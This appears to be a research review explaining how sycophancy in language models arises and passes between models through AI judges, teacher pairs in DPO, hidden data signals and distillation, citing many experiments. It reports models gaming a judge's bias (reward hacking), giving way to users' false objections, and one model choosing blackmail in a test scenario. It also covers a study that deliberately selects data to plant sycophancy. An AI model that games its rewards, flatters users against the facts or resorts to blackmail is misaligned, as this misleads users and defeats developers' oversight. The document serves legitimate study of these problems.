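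But the researchers had picked these values to find an effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, emphasizing some values, such as self-expression or context-awareness, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as clinical precision or intellectual objectivity, reduced it. The reduction from intellectual objectivity is unsurprising because its rubric calls for correcting factual errors directly. Whether AI-written rubrics push models towards agreement therefore depends on which values a developer chooses. But developers don't choose values at random, and a company building a consumer assistant may well want it to be supportive and courteous.

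Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one small model, one training method and one judge, and they warn against treating their figures as an estimate of accidental sycophancy in released models. All 41 training runs used the same judge, so comparing them shows the effect of the rubric but not of the judge's preferences. The test contained no claims labelled as valid, so it couldn't detect whether the opposite rubrics made models disagree with users who were right.

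The experiment shows how models from three companies can contribute to one assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude wrote the rubrics, OpenAI's model applied them and Meta's model learned from the scores. Rubrics are short and easy to copy. Two developers who ask the same model to write one for "supportiveness" could also get similar criteria, even if they share no training data.

### When a model finds a judge's bias

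In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a flaw in the judge. To get around this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added known biases to the scoring. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with one judge that scored answers against a rubric and another that added a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature, which was either particular words, a fixed format, praise for the answer itself or phrases of blessing.

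The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In those runs, the combined reward kept rising while the rubric judge's score levelled off or fell. The shift began between steps 68 and 478, and the rewarded feature then usually became much more common within 100 steps.

Of the four features, phrases of blessing are the closest to flattery. Training on health questions with a bonus for these phrases raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 43.2, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. This flaw in the judge removed most of the gain from training. On instruction-following tasks, where such phrases are rare, the model never learned to exploit the bonus.

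Models found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Agreement probably does, since users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. A judge's bias toward agreement could therefore be easy for a model to find, although Wang and colleagues did not test agreement. They cite reports that models in real rubric-based training have adopted a flattering tone.

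### Judges that favour answers like their own

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the term "self-enhancement bias" for the possibility that AI judges favour their own answers. A developer can avoid this bias by using a different model as the judge, but that doesn't help if judges also favour answers from models similar to them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that they do. The researchers measured how similar two models are from their answers to multiple-choice questions:

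similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would do so. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 41% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 65% of the time, their similarity is about 0.4.

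Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

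A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training, so it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. A judge that would agree with a user's false belief may also mark answers that do so as correct. The study didn't test this because its exam questions contained no user opinions.

Judges also favour models trained on their answers. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned separate copies of a small pre-trained model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned copies against one another.

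The score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than its average win rate across both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each prefer their own student in 60% of the same comparisons. GPT-4o's student then wins 60% with GPT-4o as judge and 40% with Gemini, an average of 50%. The score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%.

| Connection between judge and student | Score |
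|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A closely related model wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant model from the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between answers | 5.2% |

The figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with students based on Mistral-7B. The bias was almost as strong when the judge's influence passed through an intermediate student, which fits the possibility that habits can pass from one company's models to another's through a chain of models. It was much weaker when the student learned from the judge's choices through DPO instead of from its answers. A student therefore seems to pick up less of a model's character from its choices than from its answers, at least for the features that judges notice.

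Those features are mostly presentation. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini in a follow-up test fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. The bias was also stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. A judge's bias toward familiar style could help spread a warm or flattering manner, but these results are weaker evidence that it would spread a tendency to give in to users on facts.

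GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias towards their own students when compared with each other (a score of −0.1%). The score only detects differences between two judges, so this could mean that neither favours its own student or that both have similar preferences. It would also not detect a preference for agreement that all widely used judges shared equally.

### Choosing among many models' answers

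The best evidence against blaming AI judges is a comparison of their choices with data from a single teacher. Blank and colleagues found that the pairs GPT-4.1 judged for OLMo 3 raised the flip rate less than half as much as the full preference dataset did, while the pairs written by two Qwen models alone raised it more than the full dataset. When a judge picks from many models' answers, the chosen responses come from a mix of models, so one very sycophantic model has less influence.

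The judged pairs still raised the flip rate. Blank and colleagues suggest this could happen even if GPT-4.1 doesn't favor sycophantic answers, because larger models tend to write better answers and also tend to flip more often. A judge that picks answers purely for quality will choose more of theirs, and the student may learn their sycophancy along with their skill.

Training on AI-judged data can also affect types of sycophancy differently, so a test of only one type can miss the harm. Tülu 3 learned mostly from GPT-4o's judgments in its preference stage. Yang and colleagues found that, after this stage, the model abandoned correct answers less often (45.1%, down from 50.9%) but sided with users' opinions more often (92.0%, up from 84.8%).

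None of these comparisons isolates the judge's effect, because the models that wrote the answers changed too. A cleaner experiment would keep the answers fixed and change only the judge. The Tülu 3 team's comparison of five judges came close to this, and testing the resulting models for sycophancy would show whether the choice of judge affects it.

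## Experiments with teacher models

A developer that builds preference pairs from other companies' models trains its own model towards one teacher's answers and away from another's. To test how much the choice of teachers matters, Blank and colleagues trained the same student on the same prompts and changed only the two teachers that wrote the answers. The student's final flip rate ranged from 0.2% to 38%, depending on the teachers.

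### The rise in OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues gave the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to 49 models, most of which they had trained for the study. All 49 models answered 1,032 of the questions correctly. The researchers drew their 1,000 test questions from that set and followed each answer with the eleven objections. Questions that even the weakest model can answer are mostly easy, so a changed answer is hard to attribute to honest doubt. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the test measures whether they change their answers but not how they argue.

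OLMo-3-7B, the smaller version of the Allen Institute's model, gave way 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. How much sycophancy a training stage adds depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues don't find preference optimization mainly responsible under any of their measures, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that giving way to objections is largely absent from pre-trained models and present in every fine-tuned one.

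To find which data caused the rise, Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with each half of the preference data alone. The pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged took the flip rate to 21.1%. The delta-learning pairs, which prefer Qwen3-32B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's, took it to 38.1%. (The paper's main text gives 35% for this model, and its full results give 38.1%.)

### Why the difference between two teachers matters

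*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) introduced the method behind the Qwen pairs. In a simplified mathematical setting, the paper proves that a gap in strength between the two teachers is enough to improve even a student stronger than both, with high probability. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar effect for reasoning. Imitating answers from a weak 7-billion-parameter model made the student worse, but DPO on pairs from that model improved the student about as much as DPO on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

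The student learns from the difference between the teachers, and that difference includes more than skill. Call the chosen teacher C and the rejected teacher R, and let *p*_C(*y*) and *p*_R(*y*) be the probabilities that they write answer *y*. Given two answers *a* and *b*, the odds that C wrote *a* and R wrote *b*, rather than the other way round, are

[*p*_C(*a*) × *p*_R(*b*)] / [*p*_C(*b*) × *p*_R(*a*)]

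The logarithm of these odds is log(*p*_C(*a*)/*p*_R(*a*)) − log(*p*_C(*b*)/*p*_R(*b*)). In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores. The score that best explains the labels is therefore

*r*(*y*) = log(*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*))

DPO never computes this reward, but its objective contains one implicitly. It treats (1/β) × log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) as the score of an answer, where π₀ is the student before training, π the student after it, and β the optimization strength. (Blank and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number.) Setting the two scores equal, up to a constant, gives

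π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × (*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*))^β

Training makes each kind of answer more or less common in the student according to the ratio of its rates in the two teachers, even if it is rare in both. Suppose the chosen teacher adds undeserved praise to 4 answers in 100 and the rejected teacher to 1 in 100, so someone reading the data would see very little of it. If the answers differ in nothing else and β is 1, a student that gave undeserved praise 10% of the time before training would give it about 31% of the time afterward, far more often than either teacher.

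To apply this to flip rates, Blank and colleagues approximate the log-ratio of probabilities by the log-ratio of the two teachers' flip rates. Qwen3-32B gives way to 13.6% of objections and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, a ratio of about 22.5 and a log-ratio of about 3.1. But the training prompts contain almost no users who object to a correct answer, so DPO rarely, if ever, directly rewards giving way. The approximation therefore assumes that whatever makes Qwen3-32B more willing to give way also slightly affects its ordinary answers.

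### Fifteen more pairs of teachers

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the delta-learning prompts. They then trained 15 new versions of OLMo-3-7B, each with a different pair of teachers, both from the same family. Before this training, the student's flip rate was 12.5%. The log-ratio of the teachers' flip rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' flip rates. Ten of the pairs, including the original one, show the pattern and its exceptions.

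| Chosen teacher (flip rate) | Rejected teacher (flip rate) | Log-ratio | Student's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | +0.7 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | +0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
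| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The most striking result is in the last row, which uses the original answers with the labels reversed, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. The flip rate fell to 0.6%. Both datasets contain the same sentences, so the text of the answers alone can't explain the rise. The reversed model isn't a good replacement, though, because its accuracy on the full exam dropped from 56.3% to 39.3% and a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer.

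A chosen teacher's own flip rate predicts little about its student's. OLMo 2 7B flipped 46% of the time, but the student that learned to prefer its answers flipped only 18% of the time. Qwen3-32B flipped 14% of the time, and its student flipped 38% of the time.

The teachers' size predicts the students' behaviour about as well as their sycophancy does. The sign of the log-ratio correctly predicts whether the student's flip rate rose or fell in 14 of the 16 pairs. A rule that ignores sycophancy, and predicts a rise whenever the larger teacher wrote the chosen responses, also gets 14 right, but the two rules fail on different pairs. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its answers doubled the student's flip rate, a rise that only the size rule predicts. OLMo 2 32B is larger than OLMo 2 7B and much less sycophantic, and in that case the student followed the teachers'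 flip rates. Preferring the larger model left the student's flip rate about the same, and preferring the smaller one raised it. With only two informative pairs of models, the experiment can't fully separate the transfer of sycophancy from some other effect of preferring a stronger model's answers.

A student that learned to prefer OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 7B scored 57.6% on the full exam, against 57.7% for the student trained on the original Qwen pair, without the increase in flip rate. The sycophancy was therefore avoidable with almost no loss of exam accuracy, though accuracy is only one benefit of delta learning.

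Delta learning doesn't necessarily spread sycophancy, because larger models aren't always more sycophantic. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) found no clear link between model size and sycophancy, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted pressure better than the 72-billion-parameter one. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models held their position longer.

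### What the student learned to do

The eleven objections say that an answer is wrong without naming a better one. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" OLMo-3-7B accepted the named option 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. The rate could hardly have risen, and the teachers' behavior gave no reason to expect a rise, since Qwen3-32B gives way to these objections slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54% against 59%).

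When Blank and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on Qwen pairs, the effect on sycophancy depended on the type of objection. The model gave way more often to objections that named no alternative, but less often to objections that named one, with the rate falling from 71% to 60%.

Qwen3-0.6B may seem steadfast only because it repeats its answer unless the user supplies another, which it then usually accepts. A student that learns to move away from such a model may partly be learning to respond to what the user has just said. That would be useful in most conversations, but harmful when the user is mistaken and the student has nothing better to offer. Blank and colleagues didn't test this interpretation. They treat the difference between the two kinds of objection as unimportant because the ranking of models is mostly the same under both.

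### Contrast, imitation and judged answers

If the contrast between teachers causes the rise, training without that contrast should have a weaker effect. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B to imitate the chosen responses from the full preference dataset without showing it the rejected ones. The flip rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as the one DPO produced with the same chosen responses. Imitation can therefore still pass on some sycophancy.

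Six other methods that, like DPO, learn from both preferred and dispreferred answers produced flip rates between 32% and 45%, all at least as high as DPO's. The 45% figure is unreliable because that model often failed to give a readable answer, but the other five results support the idea that the contrast between preferred and dispreferred answers matters more than DPO's particular formula.

Tülu 3 offers a cleaner comparison between teachers and judges. Its rate was 11.4% after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 7.0% after the official DPO stage, in which GPT-4o picked among many models' answers. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the answers with Qwen3-32B's and Qwen3-0.6B's, the rate rose to 27.0%. Training the same starting model on OLMo 3's preference data, half judged and half from the Qwen pair, gave a rate of 28.6%.

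Answers from Alibaba's models thus made a descendant of Meta's Llama give in more often. OLMo 3 shows the same effect with a different starting model. This is the most direct evidence that a shared teacher can change models from separate lineages in the same way. Instella-MoE, which learned from the same two Qwen models, may have been affected similarly, though Blank and colleagues tested only the OLMo and Tülu families.

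They recommend choosing teachers that are about equally sycophantic, and suggest that having a judge choose from a large pool of models is a practical way to approximate this. GPT-judged data still raised OLMo 3's flip rate, so the approach reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

### Data that looks neutral

An audit of the OLMo 3 data would probably have found nothing wrong. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, so only those could include a user objecting to an earlier answer. Blank and colleagues searched them for user corrections and found 11 about facts, in a dataset of about 260,000 examples. In those 11, the user typically asked the model to update something it had missed, and the chosen and rejected responses both complied.

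They then tested whether the data rewards agreement more generally, as Shapira and colleagues' theory would require. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, scored how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance, without being told which response had been chosen. About 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. The labels strongly favoured accuracy. When only one response endorsed the user's stance, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the stance was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true.

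Under the earlier theory, such labels should make a model agree less with false beliefs, but the flip rate more than doubled. Audits like those Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran on human judgments can therefore miss a cause of sycophancy, because they look for it in the labels on individual pairs. The judge may also have missed subtle agreement, but the 0.5-point difference was in the wrong direction to explain the increase, which suggests that it didn't miss much.

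If a few unnoticed examples were responsible, removing them should reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used a recent method to look for such examples. It measures how the model's activations on the test questions shifted between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then ranks the training pairs by how far the difference in activations between their two responses points in the same direction. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 examples chosen this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, deleting up to 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy.

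Adding data had a steadier effect. With random samples of the Qwen pairs, the student's flip rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. It rose along much the same curve as the student's success at telling chosen from rejected responses, which is what DPO trains it to do. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the whole dataset. A developer would import little sycophancy by copying a small sample, but might still import nearly all of it after removing most of the dataset.

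### Hidden signals

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case of traits passing through innocent-looking data, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

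The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the theory Cloud and colleagues gave to explain this. Under suitable conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher. This reasoning doesn't apply to a student with different initial weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a more concrete mechanism. The student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activations that biases its behaviour and imitates the effect of the teacher's instruction.

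Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting model helps greatly but isn't essential. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control model did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model from Pythia, a family of small open models, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When one came from Pythia and the other from OLMo, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

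If sycophancy could pass only this way, it would mostly stay within one company's family of models. The Qwen pairs weren't limited to one family, since their students were OLMo and Tülu models. Answers to varied questions can also carry far more than number sequences can. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties the number effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, but Blank and colleagues updated all the student's weights.

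Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a mechanism that does cross families. They treat the log-probability of an answer *r* to a prompt *p* under an instruction *s* as approximately a product of two vectors:

log P(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ ψ(*p*, *r*) · φ(*s*)

One vector, ψ, depends only on the example, and the other, φ, only on the instruction. An instruction such as "agree with the user" corresponds to a direction, and almost any example points slightly along or against it, whatever its subject. The effect of each example is too small to notice, but thousands that point the same way can together produce the behaviour.

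To exploit this, they scored each preference pair by how much an instruction raised a teacher model's preference for the chosen response, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. In one demonstration, they instructed the teacher to answer in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, yet a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying a model's existing tendencies. This fits OLMo 3, which already gave in to some objections before DPO.

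*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) applied the method to sycophancy. A small OLMo 2 model, instructed to always agree with users and tell them what they want to hear, scored about 740,000 pairs from an older public preference collection. Hu and colleagues kept 25,000 of these pairs and trained five students on them with DPO. Four of the students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Rnj-1, were unrelated to the teacher. After training, all five shifted their factual answers towards the user's stated belief more than they had before, and more than students trained on randomly chosen pairs did.

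Selecting data this way deliberately plants a trait, so the experiment shows what ordinary preference data can carry but is weaker evidence of what it usually carries. Blank and colleagues tried the same selection on OLMo 3's Qwen pairs. Students trained on the 25,000 pairs that seemed most sycophantic were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs. On the older collection, the selection worked as Aden-Ali and colleagues had reported. Blank and colleagues attribute the small effect on the Qwen pairs to delta learning, which they say had already spread the signal evenly, leaving no especially sycophantic part to select.

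Hu and colleagues also look for such signals before training, by searching for a text instruction that would make the dataset's preferences most likely. For OLMo 3 7B trained on the selected pairs, one recovered instruction included "I will only compliment you." For the Llama and Qwen students, some of the recovered instructions showed no sign of sycophancy, so the method would miss some contaminated datasets.

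### Traits that pass through ordinary answers

Much commercial distillation uses correct answers to ordinary questions, with no rejected responses. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a disposition can pass from teacher to student through that kind of data. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered thousands of science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly.

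Three smaller student models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, were trained on these answers, then tested on management decisions that traded goals against human safety. The Qwen2.5 student, an older model from the teachers' family, avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The student based on IBM's Granite, from a different family, did so 52% and 28% of the time. Most of the difference between the teachers passed to the students even though the training data contained no mention of safety.

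The two teachers would have continued differently at about 2% of the words and symbols in the answers. When the researchers excluded those positions from training, the gap narrowed from 28 to 20 percentage points for the Qwen student and from 23 to 10 for the Granite student. Teachers based on a Mistral model produced weaker and less consistent effects, so transfer seems to depend on the particular pair of models. Tang and Yen also trained their teachers to differ sharply, and most commercial teachers would not differ that much.

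In the post *open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy studied traits that teachers already had. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy had it answer 20,000 prompts modelled on OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and trained a Qwen base model on the replies. The Qwen model then expressed more distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, though less than Gemma did. The increase persisted even when Conmy removed every reply in which a grader detected negative emotion from the training data.

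Giving in to a user and showing distress are different traits, but both show up when a user objects. The test supports the idea that filtering out examples of a trait leaves some of what transmits it in the data. Conmy also checked whether the student showed distress because it identified as Gemma. After he removed replies that mentioned Google or Gemma, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

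An experiment with another trait suggests a better remedy. Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from a Qwen model that repeats state positions on sensitive Chinese topics. The student then denied about 35% of documented facts on these topics, compared with 1% before, even though only 4 of the 20,000 prompts touched on China. Removing those 4 prompts did not help, but adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma brought the rate down to about 5%. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to add conversations in which the assistant calmly sticks to a correct answer, instead of trying to filter the teacher's data.

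Some traits passed less easily from teacher to student. Gemma 4 almost always chose blackmail in a well-known test scenario, but a Qwen base model trained on its answers almost never did. In a larger Nvidia model, the same training raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%.

### Proprietary teachers

No published experiment seems to have trained a student on a proprietary model's answers and then measured the student's sycophancy. All nine teachers that Blank and colleagues used were open models, as were the teachers in the experiments by Conmy and by Tang and Yen. This gap matters because the models that other companies are most often accused of distilling, ChatGPT and Claude, are proprietary.

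An early study of such imitation, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), covered the generation of models that included Alpaca and Vicuna. It found that students of ChatGPT copied its style much better than its ability. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) reports their main weakness as factuality and problem solving. Distillation has improved greatly since the 2023 study, and current students do gain skill from their teachers. But its finding still matters for sycophancy, because a student that copied a teacher's confident, agreeable style without its knowledge would be less able than the teacher to tell when a user was wrong.

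The closest recent work concerns a simpler trait, which model an AI says it is. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning open models on answers that GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and others gave to 1,000 everyday questions, with any mention of AI models or companies removed. A pre-trained OLMo 3 model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time after fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on people's answers.

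The likely cause is the chatbot text in pre-training data. A model that starts writing like Claude can draw on an existing association between that style and Claude's name. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect nearly vanished in two of three models. Pythia, the oldest model tested, showed little effect, and newer models with more chatbot text in their training data showed a larger one.

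Taking on Claude's identity didn't give the student models Claude's opinions. One Qwen model called itself Claude 40% of the time after training but still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, where Claude had hedged. A student could pick up a proprietary teacher's sycophancy as quickly as it picked up Claude's name if that sycophancy is mostly a matter of tone, but copying 1,000 everyday answers may not be enough if it depends on the teacher's judgment about when to hold firm. The study was exploratory, with one training run per setup, and Qwen's developers may have trained its answers about Taiwan more firmly than a general habit such as giving way.

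How a company uses a proprietary model's answers could matter as much as which model it uses. Using them as examples for supervised fine-tuning corresponds to imitation, for which Blank and colleagues found a weaker effect. Using them as chosen responses, with a weaker model's answers as the rejected ones, would recreate delta learning, and the direction of the effect would then depend on which of the two models is more sycophantic. Claude or GPT might be less sycophantic than the weaker model, in which case distilling it this way would make the student less sycophantic.

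Blank and colleagues trained only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most people use, and note that their mechanism may not fully explain sycophancy in larger models. They also tested only one kind of sycophancy, giving way to users on factual questions. A teacher pair that transfers this habit might not change how much a student praises users.

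## Tracing sycophancy through the training stages of open models

A few developers publish a copy of their model from the end of each training stage, called a checkpoint, which lets outsiders test when sycophancy appears. Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints of three small open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. The models were already about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as after preference optimization. They concluded that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

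### Scores at each stage

Each checkpoint was tested with SycEval, ELEPHANT and the opinion test from Perez and colleagues. The SycEval figure counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. On all three tests, a higher score means more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
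| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

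In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3.

Fine-tuning greatly increased social sycophancy and agreement with users' opinions, but lowered SycEval scores. The base models' scores are rough because these models often write incoherent answers. On ELEPHANT, only 15 to 48% of their responses were usable.

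The 92% figure understates the later changes. After SFT, Tülu 3 had 83% of the sycophancy it later showed on the opinion test, counting only the excess over the neutral 50%. Preference optimization raised its log-odds of siding with the user by about 0.7, not far below the rise of 1 in the theory's worked example.

The ELEPHANT averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. Preference optimization changed how OLMo 3 answered Reddit posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The share of answers that validated the poster rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, and the share that avoided clear guidance rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, but the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. The average in the table includes only the change in validation.

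OLMo 3's largest late increase in opinion score, 11.7 points, came in its final reinforcement learning stage, after preference optimization. Tülu 3's final reinforcement learning stage raised its score by 1.5 points. OLMo 3's final stage uses an AI judge for chat prompts, whereas Tülu 3's uses only tasks that a program can check. The judge could explain the difference, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

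### Searching the training data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues then looked for the data responsible. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a trait sometimes corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find a direction for sycophancy, they took 450 prompts from the opinion test, each of which offers two lettered options. They recorded the activations *a* at the answer letter twice, once for the option that agreed with the user and once for the other, and averaged the differences:

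*v* = average of [*a*(agreeing letter) − *a*(disagreeing letter)]

Both times the prompt is the same, so most of what the activations encode about the prompt cancels out. The agreeing option was A in exactly half the prompts, which keeps the direction from simply encoding a preference for that letter.

As a check, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations while the models answered 20 leading questions, such as whether it would be romantic to propose to someone during a best friend's wedding vows. An AI grader scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3, so there is less evidence that the direction represents sycophancy in that model.

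Each training example *x* then received a score:

*s*(*x*) = (*ā*(*x*) − μ) · *v̂*

Here *ā*(*x*) is the example's average activation, μ is the average over all the sampled training data, and *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than the average training example does.

SFT and preference data had similar average scores. They were equal in SmolLM3 (0.025), while SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001) and lower in OLMo 3 (0.052 against 0.066). But SFT showed the models 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

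In both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two of those four were persona datasets, in which a model writes tasks around invented people. A typical task is to calculate how much a Mr. Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to name individuals and use cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". The direction may therefore partly track a friendly style or the presence of a described person. But neutral-looking data can also carry sycophancy, as the teacher experiments showed, and the score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

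The rankings are also unstable in places. Ranking the datasets with a direction taken from the base model gave an almost unrelated order for Tülu 3 (a correlation of 0.18) but a closely matching one for OLMo 3 (0.91). Very short answers tend to get extreme scores, which affects some of the top datasets.

Comparing the number of examples probably understates the effect of preference data. DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, and in all three families the chosen responses scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, 125,000 Qwen pairs tripled OLMo 3's flip rate, although the model had already trained twice on about two million SFT examples.

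### Who wrote the fine-tuning data

Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data may matter more for sycophancy than users' preferences do. This argument depends on where the SFT answers came from, and many came from frontier models that had already been through preference training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the influence of that earlier training.

A model that learned to flatter by imitating such answers would already be sycophantic before its own preference training, so that training would add little. The results therefore weaken the idea that these models became sycophantic mainly through their own preference data, but sycophancy may still have reached them through distillation.

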